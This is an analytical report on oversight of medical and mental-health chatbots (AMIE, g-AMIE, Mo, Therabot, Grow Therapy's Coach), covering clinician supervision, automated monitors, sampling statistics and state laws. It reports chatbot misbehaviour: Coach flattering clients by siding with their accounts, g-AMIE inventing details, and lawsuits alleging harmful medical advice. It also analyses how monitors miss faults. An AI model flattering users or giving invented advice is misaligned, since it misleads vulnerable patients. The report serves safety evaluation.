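Someone who gets no answer from the operator can try a regulator. In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused, and patients can report problems to the FDA themselves. It is unclear whether Tessa was a device. Its designers meant it to prevent an illness, but NEDA advertised it as "a wellness chatbot", and device law exempts software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle. A user could hardly be expected to know whether it counted as a device. Medical boards take complaints about the doctors they license, but chatbots have no such licence. Utah has a complaint line for its experiment with AI prescription renewals, so patients there at least know whom to contact.

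Such routes have become more necessary as people have turned to general chatbots. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) reports that in a March 2026 poll by the health research group KFF, 32% of US adults said they had asked AI health questions in the past year. Jacobson, Lampe and Fitzsimmons-Craft (2025), in *From Skepticism to Support*, write that general-purpose AI often produces harmful content in response to prompts about eating disorders, though two of them helped develop Tessa and favour specialised tools. Psychiatric Times' *Chatbots Are Dangerous for Eating Disorders* (2025) criticises companies for releasing popular chatbots without systematic ways to identify, report and correct harm.

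Some users have gone to court instead. In July 2026 a Florida man sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's medical advice discouraged him from getting treatment and that he nearly died of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. In October the family of a Seattle woman with epilepsy sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. She had died after tapering off her medication, and the family alleges that ChatGPT gave her dangerous and inaccurate advice. Iowa's attorney general also sued OpenAI that month, but Tanatarova describes that case as about harm to children and deception rather than medical advice. These are all allegations, and a court would have to decide what ChatGPT advised and whether it caused the harm.

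If the Florida man's account is accurate, his case also shows that a report button would have been little use to him, because a patient whom a chatbot has wrongly reassured has no reason to complain until he is in hospital.

Unlike a complaint form, a lawsuit can force a company to hand over its records, as the court did with UnitedHealth. But it takes years, and usually requires a serious injury and a lawyer willing to take the case. The risk of being sued can also discourage companies from collecting user reports, because the reports can become evidence that the company knew about a danger. Courts could counter this by treating a failure to look for errors as negligence in itself. A draft bill in Utah would establish when developers, doctors and health organisations are legally responsible for AI errors that harm patients. Such a law would encourage feedback channels more if it put companies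 that promptly investigate user reports in a better legal position than those that never ask for any.

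## A doctor on every conversation: Google's AMIE and similar trials

A health service can look for bad answers without waiting for a complaint or a lawsuit by having clinicians read what its chatbot writes. In several trials, they read every conversation. A doctor who reads a reply before the patient does can stop a mistake from reaching her, while one who reads it later can only correct it and hope she has not acted on it yet.

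### Watching AMIE in a Boston clinic

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a Google chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. Earlier studies used actors as patients. In 2025 a primary care practice at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tried AMIE with real patients who had booked urgent but non-emergency appointments.

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 114 patients started a text chat with AMIE up to five days before their appointment, and 100 finished it. Two of the 100 then missed the appointment, so most of the analysis covers 98 patients.

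A doctor watched each chat live on a video call while the patient shared her screen. Seven specialists in internal medicine did this work. Their training told them to stop the chat if they saw any of the following:

- an immediate concern that the patient might harm herself or someone else;
- significant distress caused by the chat;
- potential for clinical harm;
- a request from the patient to stop.

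The patient knew that a doctor was watching the chat but could not see the doctor. AMIE's messages appeared without anyone's approval while a doctor watched and could step in, an arrangement known as human-on-the-loop oversight. The messages included a list of possible diagnoses, which the doctor and patient saw at the same time. After the chat, the doctor talked to the patient to clear up questions and correct any errors.

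The supervisors stopped none of the 100 conversations and added or corrected something in three. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, which the patient did not have. Another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third case, AMIE had said that a past operation was still to come.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study, and many of the researchers work for Google. Google's Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) acknowledge in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* that because the study had no comparison group, it can't support quantitative claims about how AMIE compares with the clinic's usual way of working.

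### What zero stops can show

Zero stops in 100 conversations is compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3%, according to a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. The practice had 1,452 urgent visits during the study. If AMIE had talked to all those patients, a 3% rate would have meant about 44 stops.

Even that limit holds only if AMIE stayed the same throughout. After 50 conversations, the researchers switched it from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become slow. They expected quality to fall only slightly, and they may be right. But each version was used in only about 50 conversations, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 6%.

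The number of stops is a poor measure of AMIE's errors, because a supervisor who noticed a mistake could correct it in the talk afterwards and had little reason to interrupt unless the danger was immediate. The three conversations with remarks are probably a better guide to how often a doctor had something to add. Three in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 9%.

Doctors supervising a conversation live can't catch some errors. Eight weeks after the appointments, doctors reviewed the patients' records to establish the final diagnosis. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses had included it, or something very close, in 88 of 98 cases. The other ten patients had read a list without it, which their supervisors could hardly have known at the time.

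Nobody planted errors to test the supervisors, so the zero could in principle mean that they missed something. But three other doctors rated each transcript and rarely gave a poor mark, which is decent evidence against this. They found that AMIE had asked too little about medication in one case and about past illnesses in two. Some of these raters came from the same group as the supervisors, but none rated a chat she had supervised.

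The choice of patients is a bigger limitation. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and anyone whose main complaint concerned mental health. AMIE sent nobody to emergency care, so the study did not test whether it can recognise a patient who needs it, which is perhaps the most important thing such a system has to do.

The exclusions were also hard to enforce. Two patients had booked for one problem but told AMIE about another, one a pregnancy and the other a mental health concern. Both were among the 14 people who started a chat but didn't complete it, so they are not counted among the 100 conversations without a stop. A clinic that used AMIE routinely would often see such patients.

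### g-AMIE: no advice until a doctor approves it

Google has also tested a design in which the patient gets no diagnosis or plan until a doctor has approved it. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, call it g-AMIE, for "guardrailed AMIE". It works as follows:

1. The chatbot takes the patient's history. It keeps a private list of possible diagnoses and asks questions to tell them apart.
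2. A second AI component checks each reply before the patient sees it. If the reply contains individual advice, meaning a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to this patient, the component rewrites it, up to three times.
3. The chatbot summarises what it has learned, asks the patient to correct the summary, and says that a doctor will see the conversation.
4. A third component writes a clinical note and drafts a message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps.
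5. A doctor opens the "clinician cockpit", a screen that shows the transcript, the note and the draft message side by side. She can edit the note and the message. Then she either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

This is human-in-the-loop oversight of the diagnosis and plan, but no human checks the conversation while it is happening. If a patient asks whether she might have cancer, g-AMIE tells her that it can't discuss specific possibilities, and she has to wait for the doctor. That wait is acceptable for a sore knee, but a patient with a possible heart attack needs a faster way to get help.

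Vedadi and colleagues tested the design with actors in 60 scripted cases. Each case went to g-AMIE, a primary care doctor with up to about five years' experience, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant (clinicians who often work under a doctor's supervision). The human clinicians also had to withhold advice and write a note and a draft message. More experienced doctors then reviewed all the cases in the cockpit without knowing who had taken the history. Independent doctors rated the results, and an automated evaluator scored the accuracy of the diagnoses.

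| Result | g-AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation free of individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Most likely diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

These numbers look very good for g-AMIE, but the comparison puts the human clinicians at a disadvantage. Doctors don't normally interview patients by typing, and they usually give advice during the conversation. Vedadi and colleagues warn against using the results to judge how well these clinicians practise. All of the researchers work for Alphabet, which funded the study.

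The findings about the reviewing doctors matter more for oversight, and they are less favorable. The independent raters considered the reviewer's decision appropriate in only half of the g-AMIE cases. In 43.3% they thought the reviewer had not edited the message properly, and in the other 6.7% that the reviewer had too little information to decide. They rated the reviewers' decisions even worse for the human clinicians' cases, so the problem isn't specific to AI.

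The edits also didn't improve g-AMIE's diagnoses overall. They made the diagnoses better in about four of the 60 cases and worse in 13. When the draft is usually right, a doctor who changes it has more ways to make it worse than to improve it. In the simulated inbox, doctors corrected too little, missing two thirds of the planted errors, whereas here some doctors replaced good suggestions with worse ones.

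The review still had some value. Vedadi and colleagues found that reviewers consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had invented and often added a warning or a more urgent referral. The score for diagnostic quality does not count those changes, although they may be the ones that prevent harm. The reviewers also had no training in the task, and some wanted options that the cockpit lacked, such as phoning the patient, ordering a test or calling an ambulance.

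### Mo and Therabot: checking after the patient has read the reply

The French health insurer Alan runs a chat service where members can ask a doctor questions. In 2024 it added a chatbot called Mo. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-week trial in which Alan offered Mo to a random half of the patients with suitable questions. Of the 474 patients offered Mo, 340 accepted and 298 completed a conversation.

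Mo's replies go straight to the patient. A general practitioner (GP) must then rate each one within 15 minutes, using one of four buttons. The lowest rating hides the message from the patient and requires the GP to take over. The GP can also stop Mo at any time. When the conversation ends, the GP reviews all of it and then writes to the patient to confirm or add to the advice.

Mo sent 1,265 messages. The GPs rated 45 of them (3.6%) as poor and hid three. According to the study, the hidden messages did no harm. The GPs judged none of the 298 conversations dangerous overall, but flagged one for potentially dangerous inaccuracies.

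Mo typically answered in about 12 seconds, patients wrote back in about a minute, and Mo sent around four messages per conversation. A typical exchange could therefore be over in five or six minutes, before the fifteen-minute deadline for the first rating. The GPs may well have been faster than the rule required, but the rule alone doesn't ensure that a doctor sees a bad answer before the patient closes the app. The final message from the GP is probably the stronger safeguard, because every patient who completes a chat should get it, and few are likely to have acted on the advice by then.

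Another weakness of the safety figures is that the GP who supervised a conversation also graded it, so any error she overlooked would be missing from the results. The GPs graded only Mo's conversations, so the study can't show whether Mo made more mistakes than they do. Random assignment served only to compare patients' experience. Patients offered Mo were slightly more satisfied than those who went directly to a GP (4.58 against 4.42 out of 5), though only a fifth of patients gave a rating. Alan paid for the study, and five of the six researchers work there.

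Staff also checked the responses of Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, but more slowly. Heinz and colleagues tested it in a randomised trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. The trial enrolled 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half got Therabot and the rest went on a waiting list. According to the National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, trained staff checked all of the chatbot's responses after it had sent them, and contacted the participant if one was inappropriate.

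The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* reports that staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct Therabot, for example when it gave medical advice. The safety cases mostly arose from what participants said, so even a chatbot that never made a mistake would need someone to respond to them. Almost three quarters of the Therabot group had no other treatment, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), so for many of them the staff may have been the only professionals who would have noticed such concerns.

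### What the supervision costs

| System | When someone checks | What the check takes |
|---|---|---|
| AMIE in Boston | As the patient reads each message | One doctor for the whole chat and a talk afterwards |
| g-AMIE | Before the patient gets a diagnosis or plan | About 60% of the time of a full text consultation |
| Mo | Up to 15 minutes after each message | A rating for every message, a full review and a message to the patient |
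| Therabot | After each message | Staff reading every response and contacting some participants |

Live supervision takes more of doctors' time than other forms of oversight. The supervisor in Boston was never the doctor the patient was about to see, so her time was in addition to the normal appointment. If each session took half an hour, which is a guess, supervising all 1,452 urgent visits would have taken 726 hours. Brodeur and colleagues call the method "resource intensive" and present it as a gold standard for research. It would make little sense as a permanent arrangement, because the supervising doctor could take the patient's history herself instead of watching a chatbot do it.

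Reading conversations afterwards takes much less time than watching them live. Therabot's users spent about six hours each with it on average, or around 620 hours in total, and sent about 26,000 messages. If Therabot answered each message and a reader needed ten seconds per answer, checking them all would take about 73 hours, roughly an eighth of the time needed to watch live. But a suicidal message sent at night might wait until someone reads it in the morning.

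With g-AMIE, a doctor could review about five patients in the time three full consultations would take. However, the consultation times come from an earlier study in which doctors typed to their patients. Typing is probably slower than talking, so the saving over an ordinary appointment could be much smaller. Reviewers also described the editing as mentally demanding, partly because g-AMIE's notes were long.

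Vedadi and colleagues argue that their design removes the bottleneck of clinician availability, but this seems only partly true. The doctor no longer has to be free when the patient wants to talk, which helps a clinic with quiet mornings and busy afternoons. But every patient still needs a doctor's time, so a clinic with too few doctors would soon have a queue of unread cases.

It is even less clear whether Mo saves any time. Lizée and colleagues leave doctors' workload to future research. A GP who must read the whole exchange, rate every message and then write to the patient may not finish much sooner than one who answers the question directly.

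Services can spend less by letting software choose which conversations staff read. In the pilot described in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, an automated alert went off for 8% of participants. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and found that none required them to contact the participant. That workload is manageable, but staff won't catch problems that the alert misses. Services can also read a random sample, as the therapy company Grow Therapy did with its 350,000 coaching conversations.

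### From the trial to ordinary care

Nick Jacobson, a clinical psychologist who helped develop Therabot, told NPR that "one of the things that doesn't scale well is humans" (MPR News, *The (artificial intelligence) therapist can see you now*, 2025). He monitored all the messages himself during the Therabot trial, according to MedPath's *First clinical trial shows AI therapy bot effective for depression and anxiety*. He warned that most commercial therapy apps probably have no trained researchers monitoring messages.

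After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group. A drop of five points is clinically meaningful. The trial tested the chatbot with staff who corrected it and followed up on people in danger. Most participants probably never heard from the staff, so the average benefit might remain without them, but the safety record might be worse. A company that sold a similar chatbot without the staff could fairly cite the trial as evidence of benefit, with some caution, but not of safety.

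AMIE's supervisors said so little that their corrections can hardly explain its good results, but their presence might. Brodeur and colleagues point out that patients who know a doctor is watching may answer more carefully and be less inclined to argue with the chatbot or test it. The patients were also younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients, had to speak English and own a computer, and received $25 to $50 for taking part.

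The supervisors worked in unusually good conditions, with one patient at a time, clear instructions and no other task. In ordinary care, a doctor might have several chats open between appointments, and after a hundred uneventful ones she would reasonably expect the next to be uneventful too.

The Boston study hints that oversight may slip when doctors are busy. Dedicated supervisors covered every chat, and the clinic's own doctors were supposed to receive AMIE's transcript and summary before seeing the patient, which gave them a second chance to catch mistakes. But these doctors also had a clinic to run, and in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, more than a quarter, they said they had not had a chance to look at either document. The researchers blame this partly on the clumsy process of emailing transcripts, and better software would probably help.

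Mo comes closest to ordinary use, because Alan's regular GPs did the checking as part of their job. Three weeks is too short to show whether they stayed attentive, but Alan has the data to track how quickly the GPs rate each message and how often they choose "poor". If the poor ratings became rarer over a year, either Mo would have improved or the GPs would have stopped looking closely. Alan could tell which by having a second doctor rate some of the same messages without seeing the first rating.

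## Grow Therapy's sampling of 350,000 coaching conversations

Grow Therapy, a US company that connects patients with more than 25,000 licensed therapists, offers its clients a chatbot called Coach to use between sessions. Nobody approves Coach's messages before clients see them, and the company's clinicians read only some of the conversations afterwards. In *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026) describe how the company oversaw 352,649 conversations in about ten months. They argue that reviewing every output would not work at this scale and might make clients less safe.

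Three of the paper's five authors work at Grow Therapy, one advises it, and one is collaborating with it on research. The adviser and the collaborator are at Stanford University, and Grow Therapy (2026) announced a research partnership with Stanford in June. The paper explains the design of the oversight well but gives few figures on its effectiveness.

### Three layers of oversight

The first layer is the work Grow does before release. Psychologists wrote the instructions for the chatbot to act as a coach by helping clients reflect and practise skills from therapy. It must not diagnose, recommend medication, change a treatment plan, guide clients through trauma or handle a crisis. If one of these comes up, it should direct the client to their therapist or other help.

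Grow then tests each version on simulated conversations. In one, a client asks for help with anxiety and gradually reveals that she is taking more medication than prescribed. A test of single replies would miss this danger because it emerges over several messages. Other tests check whether the chatbot can be tricked into breaking its rules, and an outside security company looks for weaknesses. Versions that pass go into a live comparison with the current version.

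In the second layer, a separate language model checks the client's message for signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis, partner violence or a medical emergency while Coach prepares a reply. If the concern is mild, Coach asks about it and suggests sources of support. If it is serious, the system pauses the chat, shows a crisis line number and alerts the therapist, who decides whether to switch Coach back on.

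This check screens the client's messages for danger, so it probably wouldn't stop a bad reply to a harmless-looking message. It also depends on the therapist noticing the alert. According to Grow Therapy's *Coach*, a guide for therapists, nobody at the company monitors chats live, and alerts appear in the therapist's dashboard. Scult and colleagues don't report how quickly therapists respond.

In the third layer, an automated evaluator scores every finished conversation using a guide written by Grow's clinicians. The criteria include empathy, safety and whether Coach kept to its role. Psychologists and social workers then read some of the conversations. They prioritize those that set off a safety alert, and read more of the low-scoring and unusually long ones. They also read a random sample of conversations that the system did not flag.

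### Two faults and their fixes

The reviewers found that the safety system was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services they did not need. This interrupted the chat at a bad moment and might have taught clients to avoid mentioning panic. Grow adjusted the thresholds, and Scult and colleagues report that needless interruptions fell without making the system worse at detecting real danger.

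They give no numbers for either result, and the second would be hard to establish. A panic attack can feel like a heart attack, and the system is supposed to catch medical emergencies, among other things. To show that the new thresholds still caught them, Grow would need a large set of conversations involving real emergencies.

The other fault was that when a client described a conflict, Coach accepted her account of the other person instead of helping her consider her own part. Grow traced this partly to the chatbot's memory, because Coach's replies increasingly reflected the client's view over a long conversation. The company reduced how much of the earlier conversation the model could see, and Coach's score for avoiding flattery improved, though Grow did not say by how much. A possible drawback is that Coach could now miss something important, such as an early remark about skipping medication.

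Both faults were patterns across many conversations, which reviewers are well placed to notice. A therapist who saw only one client's chat might have thought Coach was being kind.

The paper includes a mock conversation that shows how an evaluator could pass a conversation with the second fault. A client complains about a friend with bipolar disorder, and the chatbot calls the friendship unhealthy and supports ending it. The evaluator rated the chatbot "unacceptable" for flattery, effectiveness and keeping to its role, but rated the conversation's overall quality "acceptable". If Grow selected chats for review by the overall score alone, a clinician might never see one like this.

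Another of the evaluator's measures could even count the fault as an improvement. The evaluator found that clients used more positive or hopeful language by the end of 61.9% of conversations, but a client may well sound more hopeful after hearing that her friend is to blame. There is also no comparison with clients who wrote in a diary or used a different chatbot. *Responsible AI in mental health*, an earlier white paper by Ramotar, Scult and colleagues (2026), sensibly called such data "early signals, not clinical proof".

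### How much the automated evaluator misses

Clinicians confirmed low quality about four times as often in conversations the evaluator had flagged as in those it had not. They would therefore find about four times as many poor conversations per hour by reviewing flagged ones rather than unflagged ones, if both take equally long to read.

The evaluator could still be missing most of the poor conversations. Suppose it flags 10,000 of 100,000 conversations, and 20% of the flagged ones and 5% of the rest are poor. It would then catch 2,000 poor conversations and miss 4,500, so it would catch 31% of them.

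If the evaluator flags a fraction *f* of all chats, and flagged chats are four times as likely to be poor as unflagged ones, it catches 4*f*/(1 + 3*f*) of the poor ones, however common poor chats are. It would have to flag a fifth of all chats to catch half of the poor ones. Scult and colleagues say the flags capture "a substantial proportion of quality concerns", but they don't report what share of chats the evaluator flags, so nobody outside the company can check this.

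The factor of four may be too high. The paper does not say whether clinicians knew the evaluator's score when they gave their own. If they did, some may have marked a chat down because the evaluator had. Grow also compares the evaluator's scores with clinicians' ratings but doesn't publish how often the two agree.

The evaluator may also miss omissions, as other evaluators did in clinical notes. The worst fault in a coaching chat may be a question that Coach never asked. A more specific scoring guide might help. *TherapyGym* (2026) uses indicators such as whether the chatbot checks what the patient wants from the session, which is easier to judge than "effectiveness". But a guide can only include omissions that someone anticipated.

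One result suggests that the evaluator also raises false alarms. Clinicians were less likely to see a problem in a low-scoring conversation if the safety system had stepped in. Scult and colleagues take this as a sign that the safety system had already fixed the problem. The evaluator may also give conversations low scores just because they stop abruptly.

### The 99% figure

When it launched Coach in April 2026, Grow Therapy (2026) announced that the safety system had "correctly identified 99% of potential safety concerns" in its quality reviews. It did not give the number of conversations or explain how it calculated the figure, which does not appear in the later paper.

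The calculation matters because the concerns the system missed are in chats it did not flag. Suppose the system flags 99 of 100,000 chats, all 99 of them dangerous, and clinicians read them all. They also read 1,000 of the remaining chats at random and find one dangerous chat. Among the chats they read, the system caught 99 of the 100 dangerous ones, or 99%.

But the clinicians read only about one in 100 of the unflagged chats, so the one missed case they found suggests roughly 100 among all the unflagged chats. On that estimate, the system caught 99 of about 199 cases, or half. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single case, but it is a better guide than the 99% figure. Grow may have accounted for this, but outsiders can't tell unless it publishes its method.

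### How many chats someone has to read

By reading a random sample of chats, clinicians can find faults that the software isn't set up to flag and that staff didn't think to look for. They are more likely to find a fault if it is common or if they read more chats.

Suppose one unflagged chat in 10,000 contains a dangerous reply. The chance that a randomly chosen chat is free of it is 0.9999. The chance that 1,000 such chats are all free of it is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, which is about 0.90. Clinicians who read 1,000 chats therefore have only about a 10% chance of seeing the fault even once. In general, if a fault occurs in a fraction *p* of chats, a random sample of *n* has this chance of including at least one:

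1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If clinicians read *n* chats and find no fault, the same formula gives an upper limit on *p*. The usual limit is the value at which a sample with no faults would happen only 5% of the time, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. When *p* is small, the left side is close to *e*^(−*pn*), and *e*^(−3) is about 0.05, so *pn* must be about 3. The upper limit is therefore about 3/*n*, which is the rule of three already applied to AMIE's 100 conversations.

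| Chats read at random | Chance of seeing a fault in 1 of 100 chats | In 1 of 1,000 | In 1 of 10,000 | Upper limit if no fault appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% | 3% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 10% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 26% | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 95% | 0.01% |

A sample of 1,000 chats with no faults is still consistent with a fault rate of 0.3%, which would mean more than 1,000 faulty chats among Grow's 350,000. Clinicians would have to read about 30,000 chats to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in one chat in 10,000. At five minutes each, that would take 2,500 hours.

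The table also assumes that the reader recognises every fault she sees. If she recognises only a third, as doctors did with the planted errors in the simulated inbox, her chance of finding the one-in-10,000 fault in 1,000 chats drops from about 10% to 3%, and the upper limit after a clean sample triples to 9/*n*.

Reviewers can do much better with targeted sampling when they know what they are looking for. If clinicians suspect that Coach gives bad advice about doses, they can search for chats that mention medication. If the fault occurs in one in 100 of those chats, reading 300 gives them a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They still need a random sample to find faults that nobody suspects, although it will mostly reveal the common ones.

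Scult and colleagues advise therapists to ask how often clinicians review an AI tool's conversations, but they don't give that figure for Coach in their paper. According to the launch announcement, clinicians "regularly" audit safety flags and random samples, while according to the guide for therapists, a small team may read messages "on rare occasions". Both descriptions could be true if the sample is small. Clinicians who read 1% of the conversations would read about 3,500, but if most of those were flagged, the random sample might be too small to reveal much.

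The paper also gives no estimate of how often the system misses a client in danger. Grow could provide one by reporting how many randomly selected unflagged chats clinicians read and how many of those showed a client in danger.

### The vigilance argument

Scult and colleagues argue that people are poor at watching for rare events, and that the task gets harder as AI improves because there are fewer errors to find. They write that even highly motivated people struggle to keep up their attention for more than 30 minutes. They cite *Researches on the Measurement of Human Performance* by Norman Mackworth, a psychologist who studied the problem of radar operators missing signals during the Second World War. He had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours and respond to its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour.

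Reading a chat should be easier than watching the pointer, because a clinician can reread a message, take a break or ask a colleague, while the pointer's jump was over in a moment. Mackworth's result is therefore a reason to keep review sessions short, but it is weaker evidence that clinicians can't review conversations.

The simulated inbox is closer to the work Grow's clinicians do, and doctors there missed most of the errors. This supports the claim that clinician review is unreliable, but most of those misses can't be explained by rare errors or a long shift, because flawed drafts were common and the session was short. Clinicians in Grow's third layer could make the same mistakes, though they will probably be more alert when reading flagged chats, where problems are more common, than when reading the random sample. Grow could measure how often they miss problems by mixing in a few conversations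 with known faults, but the paper doesn't mention such a test.

Scult and colleagues also warn about asking one clinician to review hundreds of conversations. Their figures suggest that this wouldn't be necessary if each therapist read her own clients' chats. More than half of the network's 25,000 therapists have at least one client who uses Coach. Dividing about 35,000 conversations a month among 12,500 therapists gives an average of fewer than three each, though the number must be higher for some therapists and has probably grown with use.

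A client's own therapist also has an advantage over any evaluator, because she may know, for example, that the sister the client calls "selfish" has been paying the client's rent. Therapists can already read these chats in Grow's system, but Scult and colleagues don't report how often they do. Many might not read them, since the doctors at the Boston clinic often had no chance to look at AMIE's transcripts. Grow would probably have to pay therapists for the time they spend reading.

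According to Grow Therapy's *Use coach in the iOS mobile app*, clients can also limit their therapist's oversight by switching to a private mode, in which the therapist sees messages only if the software detects a possible safety concern. Some people will be more honest in private mode, which is a good reason to offer it. But in those chats the therapist relies entirely on the software she is supposed to oversee to flag messages for her.

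The vigilance argument is therefore weaker against reading every chat afterwards than against approving every message in advance. The best objection to advance approval is the delay. A client who can't sleep at three in the morning would have to wait for her therapist to wake up, and by then she might not need the reply.

### The case for a clinician's approval

Grow's clinicians read conversations only after the client has seen the replies. A fault in one of every 10,000 conversations would affect about 35 of Grow's 350,000, and clinicians who read 1,000 at random would probably see none of them. If clinicians had to approve every message before it was sent, they would stop about 12 of the faults even if they caught only a third. Stopping those 12 might justify a lot of delay and expense when the fault could contribute to a suicide.

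Approval also makes a licensed person responsible for what the client reads. The American Psychological Association's 2025 guidance, which Scult and colleagues cite, emphasises substantive oversight by clinicians. In Engadget's *Illinois is the first state to ban AI therapists*, Illinois state representative Bob Morgan argued for his state's law by saying that people in crisis had turned to AI without realising it, and that it had pushed them towards dangerous behaviour.

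The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, allows AI to generate treatment plans and therapeutic recommendations only if a licensed professional reviews and approves them. It bars professionals from letting AI hold any therapeutic conversations with clients, make independent therapeutic decisions, or "detect emotions or mental states". Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

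Calling the chatbot a coach would probably not avoid the ban. The Act's definition of therapeutic communication includes offering empathy or reassurance to someone in distress in a clinical or professional setting, which is much of what Coach does. The Act exempts publicly available self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy, but Coach is available only to Grow's clients. The ban on detecting mental states could also cover the second layer, because a model that looks for suicidal thoughts is arguably detecting a mental state. If so, the law prohibits one of the better safety measures as well as the chatbot.

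*Governing AI for Mental Health* (Aldhalimi, 2026) points out other problems. The Act excludes physicians from its definition of a licensed professional, so a psychologist may face a penalty for using a tool that a psychiatrist can use with the same patient. It also has no exception for FDA-approved products. And patients can leave the clinic and use an unregulated chatbot.

That last problem seems the most serious. Grow does not offer Coach in Illinois, Maine or Nevada, presumably because of those states' laws. A client in Chicago can still tell a general chatbot about her distress, and no therapist will get an alert. Scult and colleagues say their clients generally see the benefits of a supervised tool over a general one, but clients in those three states can't choose Coach.

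Laws on companion chatbots, which people use for ongoing conversation and emotional support, could fill part of this gap. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists protocols for users in crisis among the laws' common themes. But the 12 states do not include Illinois, Maine or Nevada.

### Other states' rules

Seven states had banned AI therapy chatbots by November 2026, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026). The laws vary in scope. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026), Colorado's law prohibits the chatbots outright, while Tennessee's covers AI systems that present themselves as qualified mental health professionals. Vermont's bars AI from delivering mental health services "independently", which might allow a tool that a therapist supervises.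 Rhode Island's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

California nearly joined them with a bill that would have let professionals use AI for limited support tasks but barred it from interacting with clients independently. According to a California Senate press release, AI can be a professional's tool but "cannot be the professional itself". LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records that the bill passed the Senate 40 to 0 and the Assembly 74 to 1, but the governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026.

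Utah allows mental health chatbots and gives companies some protection from liability if they adopt certain safety measures. To qualify, a company must describe how licensed professionals took part in developing its product. Aldhalimi objects that the law does not define meaningful involvement, so a company could comply with very little of it. Grow's three layers of oversight go well beyond that minimum, but a company with weaker oversight could describe it in much the same words. A state could tell them apart by requiring each company to report how many randomly chosen chats its clinicians read and how many dangers they found that the software had missed.

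## Expert panels rating medical content: Penda Health and NOHARM

A count of the conversations a company's clinicians have read is of little use if other clinicians would have judged them differently. Expert reviews try to make judgements consistent by giving several doctors the same written criteria and comparing their answers. Doctors have taken part in such reviews for AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' decisions at the Kenyan clinic network Penda Health, and for NOHARM, a benchmark of how often language models give harmful medical advice.

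### From a sample to a change

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), doctors reviewed 1,469 consultations in which Penda's clinicians had asked an early version of AI Consult for advice. The researchers drew the cases at random from each age group, in proportion to its size, so the results estimate how the tool performed across all such consultations.

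*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) describes a sample of 277 patients, whom researchers deliberately chose from the records of more than two million adults in north-west England to cover a wide range of medical complexity and medication risk. A sample like this can reveal more kinds of failure, but its error rate is not the error rate among ordinary patients. Only one expert clinician graded the results, so nobody can tell how much the grades depend on that clinician's opinions.

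Reviewers should not know anything that could sway them, such as whether a doctor or a model wrote an answer, or what another reviewer thought of it. They also need a rubric of specific questions rather than a vague one like "Is this good advice?" Agweyu and colleagues asked, among other things, whether AI Consult had invented information, whether its advice followed Kenyan guidelines, and whether harmful advice had reached the final notes. Their 30 reviewers attended a half-day workshop and practised on 30 records that four of the researchers had already scored.

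A good rubric also grades how severe the potential harm is, so that a tenfold overdose counts as worse than a follow-up appointment scheduled a week late.

Ideally, two reviewers judge each case separately, and a third decides if they disagree. A later trial of AI Consult used this method to decide whether a patient's treatment had failed (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*).

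Finally, someone has to change the product and check that the change worked. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes how Penda did this while testing AI Consult. The tool kept giving serious warnings about gaps in the patient's history. Its requests for more detail were reasonable, but meeting them all would have required too much change in how the clinics worked. Penda relaxed the threshold for these warnings but kept the warning for missing vital signs.

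### When 92% agreement is poor

Suppose two reviewers rate the same 100 answers from a chatbot:

| | Reviewer B says safe | Reviewer B says unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A says safe** | 90 | 4 |
| **Reviewer A says unsafe** | 4 | 2 |

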